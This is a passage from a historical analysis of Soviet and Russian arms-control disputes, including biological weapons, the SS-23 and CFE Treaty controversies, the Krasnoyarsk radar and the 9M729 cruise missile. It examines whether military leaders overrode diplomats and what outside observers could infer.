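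Russian diplomats told the United Nations that all offensive research had ended on the day of the decree, but the work apparently continued. On 24 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to their Russian counterpart, Andrei Kozyrev, that they were "very concerned" about aspects of the programme. The Spectator (1993) obtained the letter and reported signs that the Russian government did not fully control Biopreparat. Hansard (1993), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that the British government refused a member of parliament's request to publish the letter because the exchanges were confidential.

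In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a statement in which Moscow admitted the violation and promised access to its biological sites. Visits to some civilian sites followed, but the military institutes stayed closed. Russian negotiators insisted on equal access to American facilities, including medical laboratories overseas, and on agreed definitions and procedures before anyone entered a Defence Ministry site. By 1994, in Leitenberg's account, the ministry and the former VPK officials were reversing whatever Russian diplomats conceded. In 1996 Yeltsin told President Clinton to stop raising the matter.

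Zilinskas believes the Defence Ministry undermined Yeltsin's attempt to close the programme. American officials said much the same in the early 1990s. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin was either never serious about closing it or wholly incompetent. Yeltsin put General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who was resisting the destruction of Russia's chemical weapons, in charge of the commission that was to carry out the biological ban. He promised to dismiss Kuntsevich and three other generals but never did.

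Yeltsin's subordinates clearly concealed things from him, and he is a better example of a deceived leader than Gorbachev. But he complained about the concealment in public, so he knew about it. Appointments were one of the few things a Russian president could decide alone, so by not replacing these subordinates he tolerated what they were doing.

Valentin Yevstigneyev, one of the generals Yeltsin had promised to dismiss, was still deputy head of the Defence Ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in 1998. He told an interviewer that he had run a computer analysis of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and that the most probable cause was sabotage intended to discredit the institute there. After Putin succeeded Yeltsin, the government again claimed that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

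## Negotiators' records on conventional forces and the SS-23 missiles

The Foreign Ministry lost its argument with Yazov over biological weapons in a day, but the leadership also wanted to keep that programme secret. Two disputes in 1990 are a better test of whether the generals could defeat the diplomats, because they concerned weapons that Moscow had openly agreed to limit. In March, Washington learned that Soviet allies owned SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty had banned from the American and Soviet arsenals. In November, on the eve of signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union handed over figures that left out thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles. The generals had held a grievance against the diplomats since 1987.

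### The Oka concession

The SS-23, which the Soviet army called the Oka, was a new mobile missile. The army had tested it to a range of 400 kilometres, 100 kilometres short of the INF Treaty's lower limit, so its test record put it outside the ban. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, use transcripts, interviews and Katayev's papers to reconstruct how it was banned anyway. On 13 April 1987 Shevardnadze agreed in principle with Shultz to include shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed this the next day. Shultz had insisted that the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union kept the SS-23.

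Gorbachev and Shevardnadze avoided opposition from the armed forces by excluding them from the discussion of the concession. Akhromeyev, then Chief of the General Staff, normally attended every meeting on these missiles. On 14 April they invited him only to the later part, when the conversation had moved on to strategic arms, and nobody told him what Gorbachev had just given up. The next day's newspapers made it look as if he had attended the whole meeting. Shevardnadze later wrote in his memoirs that Akhromeyev had sat beside Gorbachev during the talks on this class of weapon and would know who had agreed to what, but the transcripts contradict this account.

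Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the concession a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him with Yazov at the end of May, after a West German amateur pilot had flown a light aircraft through the Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) described the criticism of the armed forces after the flight as part of a tightening of Party control that began when Gorbachev took office. Officers in the negotiations who kept complaining about the Oka faced threats of Party discipline. The military leaders gave way about a week before Gorbachev signed the treaty in December, and the army had to destroy 239 of the missiles. Akhromeyev called the affair the "first serious crack" between the Defence Ministry and Shevardnadze. The resentment continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the General Staff later wanted missiles of INF range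 back.

The generals' grievance over the Oka (SS-23) was weaker than they claimed. On 16 October 1987, at a meeting in Zaikov's office, Akhromeyev presented an item on whether to tell the Americans the missile's real range. A reference note in Katayev's papers put it at up to 600 kilometres for a modified version, the Oka-U. The drafters recommended keeping this secret and continuing to call the Oka a 400-kilometre missile. They also wanted to ask for a treaty covering missiles with ranges down to 400 kilometres, which would have included a planned American missile, the Lance-2. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the developers and a small circle of senior officers had always known that the Oka could fly further than it had in tests. Their account does not suggest that anyone had told Gorbachev or Shevardnadze this when they made the concession in April.

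### Missiles in allied hands

On 23 February 1990 the Bush administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had eliminated all 957 of its shorter-range missiles, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990). Within days an East German newspaper revealed that East Germany had SS-23s too. On 7 March the East German government admitted having 24, with four launchers and non-nuclear warheads. *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that the new reformist government had started destroying the launchers the month before. Ronald Lehman, director of the American arms control agency, told a Senate committee that he could not call the missiles illegal, "but we didn't know they were there, so they were covert".

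Two weeks later Czechoslovakia disclosed that it had 72 missiles that might be SS-23s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990). When the United States asked, Soviet officials confirmed that they had sent missiles to both countries and to Bulgaria, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). In September Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, complained that local officials' statements had first suggested as many as 100 missiles and that the figure was now under 50. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives 72 in all, 24 for each country, so the first Czechoslovak figure may have been the total for all three.

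The SS-23s in the armies of Moscow's allies were outside the INF Treaty because the United States had insisted that the treaty cover only the two superpowers' missiles. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that Moscow had wanted a multilateral agreement, which would have obliged West Germany to scrap its Pershing 1A missiles. West Germany then promised to destroy them voluntarily. American officials were angry in 1990 because Moscow had objected strongly to the Pershings while saying nothing about its own allies' SS-23s.

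The Arms Control Association dates the transfers to two years before the treaty's signature, which would be late 1985. If that is right, they cannot have been a way around the ban on the Oka, because nobody had agreed to ban it until April 1987. The date is hard to check because, as Hyde (1990) pointed out in *The SS-23 Issue*, American intelligence had not suspected the missiles were there and so could hardly work out afterwards when they had arrived. He accepted that a transfer before signature was technically not a violation, but he thought the Soviet Union had withheld facts the Americans needed to decide whether to sign and ratify.

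The General Staff must have known about the missiles. At the October 1987 meeting Akhromeyev also presented the agenda item on which missile data to give the delegation for the treaty's inventory, so the diplomats apparently depended on the armed forces for their figures. An accurate list of Soviet-owned missiles could still omit those in allied hands. According to Porfirenko, Katayev dealt with both arms control and arms supplies to foreign countries, so he was in a position to make the connection. But no known document shows that he or anyone else raised the matter with Shevardnadze or the delegation.

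Hyde mentioned an allegation that the transfers took place without the knowledge or approval of Gorbachev and his negotiators. He thought this would be an even bigger problem than deception, because it would mean that Gorbachev had not controlled military policy even when he had much more authority than in 1990. But Hyde also saw signs that the deployment was intentionally covert, and he left the question open. It is plausible that the diplomats didn't know about the transfers, but somewhat less plausible that Gorbachev didn't, since someone at his level would normally have approved a political step like supplying three allied governments with a new missile. Either way, the SS-23s are weak evidence that the generals overrode anyone, because the transfers probably broke no treaty and nobody has established what the negotiators knew.

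### The move beyond the Urals

The CFE dispute left a fuller record. On 18 November 1990, the day before the leaders of 22 countries signed the treaty in Paris, delegates in Vienna set out books of data about their armed forces on long tables in the Hofburg Palace. Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, remembered the "aura of a bazaar", according to a history of the treaty on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

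In July 1988 the Soviet Union had reported 41,580 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, but it now declared 20,694. American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures for all equipment were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. Soviet diplomats replied that since 1989 the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and had sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Those numbers account for only a little more than half of the fall in tanks, but the explanation was broadly true. In January 1991 American intelligence reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items, and the complaint faded.

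Moving Soviet weapons out of the treaty area before signature was lawful because the treaty did not forbid it. Western governments resented the move because the tanks still existed and could come back. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* dismissed the excuse that destroying the tanks would have cost too much, because Soviet factories had built an average of 3,400 a year under Gorbachev. The move also reduced the number of Soviet units and sites subject to inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

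The history attributes the operation to "the Soviet High Command" and does not name who ordered it. Whoever proposed it, the leadership accepted it and did not hide it. General Mikhail Moiseyev, who had succeeded Akhromeyev as Chief of the General Staff, described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990. Shevardnadze listed them in a letter to Baker on 13 October, so he knew about them five weeks before the signing and was willing to defend them. Gorbachev had announced large withdrawals from Central Europe in December 1988, and it is hard to imagine thousands of tanks crossing the Urals without him knowing.

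Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator in Vienna, may have known less. In early October he told other diplomats informally that the Soviet Union would have 1,600 units and sites open to inspection when the treaty was signed. He was wrong by at least 600. The other delegations were bound to find this out within weeks, so he would have gained very little by lying. More likely, the General Staff had not given him the new number.

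### Army divisions in the navy

The data books also revealed that the High Command had transferred three motor rifle divisions, which are ordinary army formations, to the navy and had created a new naval branch, the coastal defence forces. Soviet diplomats then claimed that none of the ground equipment in the naval infantry or the coastal defence forces counted under the treaty.

| | Declared, November 1990 | Left out: naval infantry | Left out: coastal defence |
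|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,694 | 120 | 813 |
| Artillery | 13,828 | 234 | 846 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 29,348 | 753 | 972 |

The navy accounted for 3,738 items. The Soviet Union also left out 1,791 armoured vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which it described as internal security equipment, and 18 light armoured vehicles of the civil defence forces, an omission it never explained. Western totals vary because they cover different organisations. An official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, counts over 6,000 items because it includes those of DOSAAF, a state society that gave civilians military training.

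The Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. It did not cover ships, but its listed exceptions did not include tanks under naval command. The armed forces were preparing to breach the treaty but had not yet done so, because it was not yet in force.

The armed forces stood to gain little from the transfers, since the 933 tanks were less than 5 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's ceiling. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Pentagon officials mostly regarded the transfers as "plain old chiseling" by a military that had gained influence as Gorbachev took a harder line at home. Some observers suspected a larger plan to block ratification and preserve the existing balance in Europe. The Pentagon's view fits the numbers better, because generals who wanted to wreck the treaty could have hidden far more.

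No source names the person who ordered the transfers, but Yazov defended them as Defence Ministry policy. In early December James Woolsey, the American negotiator for the treaty, flew to Moscow and met Yazov and Moiseyev. Shevardnadze was not there. Yazov refused to consider any change and said that the equipment might belong in some future treaty on naval forces. According to the account on the Federation of American Scientists website, Woolsey answered that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". Stanislav Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, attributes nearly the same words to Yazov in a different conversation, so one of the accounts is probably wrong about who said them.

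It is harder to say what Shevardnadze and Gorbachev knew before the data exchange. In July 1990 six officials, including Shevardnadze and Moiseyev, drew up proposals on the unresolved questions in the CFE talks. Katayev filed these proposals with an order by Gorbachev. On 18 September Shevardnadze reported to Gorbachev on urgent measures to finish the treaty. These entries in Porfirenko's catalogue show that both men followed the talks closely, but the titles do not mention coastal defence. Shevardnadze's October letter to Baker might settle the question if its totals already left out the navy's tanks. The Federation of American Scientists' account prints figures as if they came from the letter, but they include holdings for 18 November, which a letter written in October could only have forecast.

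Shevardnadze had good reason to oppose the transfers if he knew of them, because they risked a treaty he badly wanted for the sake of a few hundred tanks. He resigned on 20 December, warning of a coming dictatorship. Soviet military leaders refused to give way at further meetings in Houston and Brussels. On 14 February 1991, a day before the deadline for correcting the figures, the Soviet Union submitted new data that kept every disputed exemption. Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

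By March the Foreign Ministry was arguing the generals' case. The new foreign minister, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, asked Baker that month to reconsider his opposition to the transfers. Baker replied, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules."

### The settlement of June 1991

Moscow soon offered to count half of the disputed weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty* quoted an American official who took the offer as a sign that the Soviet side wanted a solution. According to Senate papers on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, Czechoslovakia's parliament had approved the treaty, but American officials understood that President Václav Havel would not sign the ratification until the dispute was over. Bush wrote to Gorbachev, and Baker appealed to Bessmertnykh in late April, but neither effort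 had much effect.

In May Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington with new proposals. Lunev, in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, claims that Gorbachev had ordered the general not to come home without a solution, while Yazov had told him that he would never agree to disarm the naval divisions. Lunev does not say how he knew this. He also claims that Soviet military leaders took the advice of Moiseyev's American counterpart to move the divisions to the Interior Ministry, but the agreement left them in the navy. His account of what Gorbachev and Yazov told Moiseyev is therefore very weak evidence, though Moiseyev did act as if he had been told to settle. Bush saw him for about 15 minutes on 21 May and repeated the Western position, according to Popadiuk (1991), in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting*.

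Baker and Bessmertnykh completed the agreement in early June, largely on the terms Moiseyev had brought. The naval units kept their equipment, but it counted against the Soviet ceilings. To make room for it, Moscow promised to destroy or convert 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 1,725 armoured vehicles, the same numbers the navy held. Half of the tanks and artillery would come from beyond the Urals. The naval units were exempt from routine inspections, although inspectors could still demand to see them at short notice. The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 vehicles that did not count against the ceilings. The Americans accepted this partly because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable.

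In a separate statement, Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles beyond the Urals by November 1995. The promise was politically rather than legally binding, but it meant that the generals also had to give up much of the equipment they had lawfully moved outside the treaty area. They would probably have done better to count the navy's tanks from the start. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

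### Gorbachev's part

The CFE dispute is the best Soviet example of generals overriding diplomats, because top leaders had themselves approved the radar site and the biological weapons. In 1990 the diplomats negotiated a treaty, the armed forces altered the figures it depended on, and the Foreign Ministry then had to defend the result for six months. The Chief of the General Staff delivered the eventual settlement.

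But the generals could override the Foreign Ministry only as long as Gorbachev let them. He had excluded Akhromeyev from the decision on the Oka in 1987. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* treats his willingness to overrule the General Staff during the negotiations as a sign of how much he wanted an agreement. He almost certainly knew about the naval divisions after Woolsey's meeting with Yazov, and he let the Soviet position stand through the February deadline and Bush's letter.

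Leitenberg blames Gorbachev's inaction over biological weapons on political weakness, which may excuse him here too, especially after he lost Shevardnadze. However, he was weaker still in the spring of 1991, as power passed to Yeltsin and the republics, and that was when he sent Moiseyev to settle. His truce with Yeltsin in late April may have reduced his dependence on the generals a little, but the growing harm from the dispute probably mattered more. The Americans had frozen the CFE Treaty, the strategic arms treaty was still unsigned, and he wanted Western help for a failing economy. Once he decided that the treaties and Western help mattered more than the divisions, Moiseyev negotiated and Yazov did not stop him.

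The Defence Ministry may at first have concealed the transfers from its superiors, if it kept them from Shevardnadze until the data exchange. Grinevsky's wrong figure for inspections makes this plausible but does not prove it. From December 1990 at the latest, Gorbachev knowingly tolerated the transfers. The American protests eventually worked because he had the power to act on them, but they had little effect until Washington made ratification depend on the Soviet response.

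## What outsiders inferred from radar design and missile tests

American officials had to judge Soviet motives years before any memoirs or Party papers were available. Their judgements of the Krasnoyarsk radar can now be checked, because Soviet participants later described how the Defence Ministry chose the site. The CIA judged well, and some of the people who disagreed with it judged badly. Judgements of the 9M729 missile have not been checked this way because, as far as outsiders know, no Russian participant has described how that project began. The most important evidence consists of test flights whose records the American government keeps secret.

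### The CIA's study of June 1986

An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983. *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Soviets had by then been building it for several years, and that cloud and the long Arctic night had helped hide the work. It was a large phased-array radar, a type that steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish. Photographs showed that it broke the treaty, but not why the Soviets had put it there.

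In the study of 19 June 1986 whose title mentions the "final gap", CIA analysts concluded that the radar's main job was to detect and track ballistic missiles, and that it completed the warning network. They attributed the choice of the exact site to the practical needs of construction and maintenance, and to the cost of building and running the station. They reached these conclusions seven years before Votintsev published his memoirs. The study's summary is among the declassified papers that Smith introduces in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*.

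The CIA analysts also believed that building the radar inland would let it predict more accurately where warheads would land. A radar far behind the coast detects warheads later and so gives less warning, but the analysts did not think the loss was very large, because the station would track missiles for about as long as the others in the network did.

American intelligence could have worked out much of this from a map. It knew where the other warning radars stood and which sectors they covered, and the new one faced the sector still uncovered. According to Gertz, in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, a secret American report on Soviet violations also described the radar as filling "the last remaining gap".

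The conclusion about cost is harder to draw from a photograph. The analysts may have reasoned that a lawful site would have been in the Arctic, where building is more expensive. Hoffman, who considers the study accurate, takes its point about logistics to mean that the site was near transport. But the CIA may also have had an informant or an intercepted conversation. It deleted part of the sentence about its evidence before releasing the summary, so outsiders cannot tell. If the analysts had such a source, the study is a success for espionage and weaker evidence of how much analysts can learn from hardware.

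The study stayed secret until 2000. By then Votintsev had published his account, and Savel'yev and Detinov theirs, so none of them could have borrowed from it. That makes their agreement with the CIA about cost more convincing.

### The case for a nationwide defence

Others in Washington thought the station would help to run a missile defence. This role, called battle management, involves tracking incoming warheads, directing interceptors towards them and checking which warheads have been destroyed. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called radars of this kind the foundation of any defence of a whole territory. In remarks reproduced on the website Making the History of 1989, Reagan called the radar itself a critical part of a system for guiding missiles to protect the entire Soviet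 Union, then turned immediately to his own Strategic Defense Initiative.

Twenty senators, among them Bob Dole and John McCain, gave their reasons in a letter to Reagan, which Colin Powell enclosed with his July 1988 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. The senators wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in the nationwide defence the United States had planned in 1969. It stood near several intercontinental missile bases, which the Soviets would want to protect. The Soviets had also given up at least six minutes of warning by building it so far inland.

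The lost warning time is the best of these arguments, because it seems odd to build a warning radar where it will give less warning. But the CIA had already explained the same fact by cost and by better prediction of where warheads would land. The other two are weaker. Any radar that has to detect warheads thousands of kilometres away needs a lot of power, and a station in the middle of Siberia may be near a missile base by coincidence.

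Opinion within American intelligence was less settled than the June study suggests. Lawrence Gershwin, the national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, told a Senate hearing in 1985 that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars, which would then direct interceptors, but that this did not mean the Soviets intended to have a nationwide defence. Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, wrote to Senator William Proxmire that such radars were large, fixed and open to direct attack. Nuclear explosions could also disrupt them, an effect known as blackout. Some of his analysts therefore thought the radars less suitable for battle management than their colleagues did.

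Gates sounded more alarmed in his November 1986 San Francisco speech, *The Soviets and SDI*. He repeated the June study's main finding, that the Krasnoyarsk radar closed the final gap in early warning. He then listed the new radars, the high-acceleration interceptors around Moscow, components for defence sites that crews could set up within months, and an air-defence missile that might hit some ballistic warheads. "Cumulatively, they suggest that the USSR may be preparing" a defence of its whole territory, he said.

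Gates was defending Reagan's programme in public, and intelligence officials had been working on material for that purpose. The CIA's *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense* (1986) dates from the month before. His argument still had some merit, because radars that covered almost every approach to the country would be as useful for a nationwide defence as for early warning. Krasnoyarsk closed a gap in that coverage, which is consistent with either purpose. Which one is more likely depends on whether this radar and the rest of the Soviet programme were suited to nationwide defence.

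### What later evidence supports

Podvig's data on Soviet radars support the CIA's view. Krasnoyarsk was to have a Daryal, which covers a sector of about 110 degrees and uses wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres. To manage a battle over Moscow, Soviet designers built a quite different radar, the Don-2N at Pushkino. It has four faces, covers every direction and, by Podvig's figures, uses wavelengths of about a centimetre. Shorter waves allow finer measurements and are less affected by blackout. The Don-2N also feeds the warning network, so one radar can do both jobs, but a radar's design still indicates its main purpose.

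A nationwide defence would also have needed many smaller radars to guide the interceptors. A 1991 CIA report, which appears in Smith's volume, reassessed one type that Western analysts called Flat Twin. It could search less than 10 degrees to either side, not 45 as analysts had earlier estimated. To defend Moscow and 40 other important areas, the Soviets would have needed 500 to 570 of these radars, about 30 per cent more than the previous estimate. The CIA had already thought a rapid nationwide deployment unlikely, and now thought it even less likely.

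Gates had also warned of Soviet lasers that could interfere with American satellites. In July 1989 Velikhov took American scientists to the laser site at Sary Shagan, a visit he had first proposed two years earlier. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, told Hoffman that the lasers were comparable to industrial ones on sale in the West. The staff had been trying to bounce a beam off a satellite but had never succeeded.

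The Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could see whether it would build the defence that Gates thought possible by the early 1990s, so the absence of such a defence proves little. Votintsev's treatment of Krasnoyarsk as purely a warning station is better evidence of the radar's purpose. Moscow might one day have used the radar's data to direct interceptors, but there is no good evidence that anyone chose the site for that reason.

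The CIA got some things wrong. The Soviet accounts mention money and building conditions, but no gain in accuracy from moving inland. Like the senators, the analysts may have assumed that the Soviets must have gained some military benefit in exchange for the lost warning time. The gap in radar coverage also explains why Moscow wanted a radar but not why it chose an unlawful site, since a lawful radar at Norilsk would have closed the gap too.

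An unnamed arms control specialist in the Reagan administration came at least as close to the memoirs' account in March 1985. He told the Los Angeles Times that the treaty evidently had "low priority to the Russians", who could have built the radar on the periphery at somewhat higher cost. In September 1987 *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a comment in the same newspaper, added that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same job legally. It also claimed that nobody in the United States knew why the Soviets had built the station where they did, although the CIA had secretly offered an explanation 15 months earlier.

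Reagan's advisers could debate how to respond to the radar without knowing whether a marshal had wanted a cheaper building site or the Politburo had planned a missile defence. According to the paper that Powell sent Reagan, they all agreed that the ban on such radars was essential to the treaty, but they disagreed on whether to declare a material breach. Some objected that they had known about the radar for years and that Moscow seemed to have stopped work on it.

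It would have been hard for outsiders to find out who chose the radar site. The June study's summary attributes the siting to "the Soviets" and names no person or ministry. Satellites could not have shown that air defence officers objected to the site, or that Ustinov threatened to dismiss them. The CIA's reading is consistent with either a minister who knew the treaty and disregarded it or one who never thought about it.

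### The 9M729's two sets of flights

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, an American briefing from November 2018, describes the tests of the 9M729, a missile developed by Novator, a Russian design bureau that specialises in cruise missiles. American intelligence thought that the secret work had begun "probably by the mid-2000s". Flight tests started in the late 2000s, and Russia had finished a full programme of them by 2015.

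Coats's main evidence was that Russia had split the tests between two kinds of launcher. The INF Treaty let the parties fire a long-range cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if they intended to base it elsewhere, such as on a ship or an aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Foreign observers who saw only the long flights could take it for a naval missile, and those who saw only the short flights could take it for a lawful army missile. The engineers, however, would know from both sets of tests that the missile could reach distant targets and take off from a truck.

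If the long and short test flights used the same missile, the short flights violated the treaty. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains that, once Russia had tested the missile to the longer range, putting it on a road-mobile launcher immediately breached the treaty. By that reading, Russia was already in violation during the tests, several years before it gave the missile to army units.

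The sequence suggests that somebody in the programme had studied the treaty. Designers unaware of it would have had no legal reason to keep the truck launches below 500 kilometres, and would probably have tried at least one full-range flight from the launcher that the army would use. The State Department took this view in its annual compliance report in August 2019. It accused Russia of trying to "covertly exploit a treaty exception" (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*) and noted that Russia had never explained the tests.

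A bureau might well also test from a fixed stand before a mobile launcher simply because the stand is simpler. Once the missile had flown its full distance, a short flight would be enough to show that it launched properly from the truck. The order of the tests is therefore weaker evidence of planning than the fact that every truck launch, as far as Coats's account goes, stayed below the legal limit.

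In the same month as Coats's briefing, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, acknowledged that the 9M729 existed and that Russia had tested it, but insisted that it complied with the treaty, as The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reported. If he was right, the Americans must have confused two missiles. That is conceivable, because Coats himself said that the 9M729 closely resembled other Novator missiles and that Russia had tested lawful ones at the same site. The long flights could have been tests of a naval missile, and the short ones tests of a similar-looking army missile.

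The American government must have thought it could tell tests of the 9M729 from naval tests. It gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). It told Russia that it did not mean the R-500, an army cruise missile that Russia also calls the 9M728. If the long flights had been naval tests, Russia could have said so and named the missile. But according to Coats, its officials refused to answer questions about them and did not admit that the 9M729 existed until the Americans published its name in late 2017. Russia is secretive about lawful weapons too, so this is slightly weaker evidence of a violation than it seems, but naval tests are still an unlikely explanation.

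Novator may instead have begun with a naval missile. The long flights would then have been lawful, and the breach would have started when someone later decided to put the missile on a truck, perhaps because the army wanted it and the design already existed. Coats ruled this out when he said the 9M729 was a ground-based missile from the beginning, but he did not explain how American intelligence knew that. The timing bears on who decided, because a plan to deceive from the start would have needed approval before the first flight, whereas a late adaptation might have begun with a proposal from Novator.

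Even if the tests were a deception, outsiders could not tell from them who planned it. The planners needed to know one exception in the treaty and to control the tests, and the Defence Ministry and the bureau could have done both together. The tests might also have misled Russian diplomats, who could have read separate reports on a naval missile and a short-range army missile without seeing any conflict with the treaty. Coats nevertheless said he believed that Russia aimed to keep the United States constrained while quietly building up a force of illegal missiles. Such a plan would have been decided centrally, but Coats gave evidence only for the tests and not for the motive.

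### Range and combat use

People without access to the American flight data have estimated the 9M729's range from its size. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann starts from Russia's statement that the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728, which he thinks closely resembles an export version of the naval Kalibr missile. That would make the 9M729 about 6.73 metres long. The Russian state outlet Sputnik printed the same length in a 2019 diagram, along with a diameter of 51.3 centimetres.

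Fabian Hoffmann then works out how much fuel would fit. He allows for the folded wings, counts a quarter of the air-inlet section as extra tank and deducts a tenth of the volume for structure and fuel that the engine cannot use. This leaves room for some 433 litres, or 407 kilograms of a dense jet fuel. From published figures for the Kalibr family's engine, he estimates that it burns about 188 kilograms an hour at a cruising speed of 800 kilometres an hour. The range follows:

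407 kg ÷ 188 kg per hour × 800 km per hour ≈ 1,730 km

Several of these numbers are guesses, but the answer does not depend much on any one of them. With half the fuel, the missile would still fly more than 850 kilometres. To stay under 500, it would have to carry less than about 118 kilograms of fuel, under a third of his estimate. Russia claimed at a press conference in 2019 that the 9M729 had a small fuel tank. Fabian Hoffmann finds this hard to believe, because most of the available space would have to hold something else.

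In *Putin and the Undoing of the INF Treaty*, Leitenberg (2019) quotes an even higher estimate from an unnamed colleague, a Nordic specialist. The colleague thinks the missile is simply a Kalibr, eight metres long, with a nominal range of about 2,500 kilometres. Using a Swedish rule of thumb that a missile's practical range is two thirds of its nominal range, he puts the practical range at perhaps 1,800 kilometres, although two thirds of 2,500 is nearer 1,700. He and Fabian Hoffmann disagree about the missile's length, but both their estimates put its range at more than three times the limit.

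Both of them also suspect the 9M728, which the United States did not complain about. The Nordic specialist assumes that fuel fills four metres of the longer missile, half its length. By his estimate, the shorter 9M728 has about 1.3 metres less tank and so two thirds of the range. Most of his colleagues had expected the Americans to complain about the 9M728, which the army fires from its Iskander launchers. He thinks the United States held back because a legal complaint needed a detected or announced flight beyond 500 kilometres, and Russia had apparently never flown the missile that far.

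If the 9M728 was adapted from a naval missile, its range alone is poor evidence of a plan to break the treaty. The design bureau would have produced a long-range missile unless somebody told it to make the fuel tank smaller, so the illegal range would fit institutional momentum as well as a central decision. The long test flights are better evidence of intent, because someone had to decide to make them.

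In 2025 Ukrainian officials reported that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. If investigators could match wreckage to a ground launcher more than 500 kilometres away, and knew that Russia had not modified the missile since the INF Treaty ended in 2019, they could show that it had violated the treaty's range limit without relying on American secrets or estimates of its fuel. But a commander's use of the missile's full range in a war, six years after the treaty ended, would not show what the people who ordered it in the 2000s intended.

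### Counting back to a decision

In his memorandum of May 2019, Leitenberg tried to identify the decision itself by working backwards from the first outdoor test, which he put in 2013. He allowed five or six years for building test models and trying out components, another five or six for design and development, and about one more between the decision and the start of work. He concluded that the Russian government had decided "about 1999". Yeltsin had made Putin head of the Security Council in March of that year. In April Putin chaired his first meeting, where the council made at least four major decisions, one or more of them secret. Leitenberg presumed that one of these decisions concerned the missiles.

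His intervals add up to 11 to 13 years, which, counted back from 2013, puts the decision between 2000 and 2002. To reach the Security Council meeting of April 1999, he needs at least another year. This matters because the memorandum's most striking claim is that the decision coincided with that meeting. On his own figures, the decision came later, when Putin was already acting president or president.

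A bigger problem is that the starting date is uncertain. The American government first raised the matter with Russia in 2013, but Coats dates the first tests to the late 2000s without giving an exact year. If they began in 2008, Leitenberg's intervals place the decision between 1995 and 1997, when Yeltsin was president and Putin held no post from which he could have ordered a missile.

| Starting point | Time allowed | Decision or start of work | President |
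|---|---|---|---|
| First test in 2013, as Leitenberg assumed | 11 to 13 years | 2000 to 2002 | Putin |
| First test in 2008, one reading of "late 2000s" | 11 to 13 years | 1995 to 1997 | Yeltsin |
| American intelligence estimate | None needed | Probably by the mid-2000s | Putin |

The American dates also cast doubt on Leitenberg's intervals. If work began around 2005 and the missile flew around 2008, the first test came about three years into the project, not the ten to twelve he allows. He based his intervals on historians' findings about the development of major weapons, such as ballistic missiles and bombers. Those are a fair guide to a new design, but his colleague says in the same memorandum that the 9M729 is a Kalibr. A bureau that already had the engine, airframe and guidance would have needed much less time. American intelligence may well have missed some early work, which would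 lengthen the three years, but the evidence for a decision in the 1990s is still very weak.

Even if outsiders dated a decision correctly, it might not be the decision that broke the treaty. In a September 1986 study of the Soviet weapons industry, also in Smith's volume, the CIA found that leaders gave final approval to a weapon and its funding early in its development. If Russia kept this practice, Putin or Yeltsin could have approved a new family of cruise missiles before anyone had settled which ones would go on trucks or how far they would fly. Most of those missiles would have been lawful. The choice that broke the treaty could have come years later, in a test plan or specification that never reached the president.

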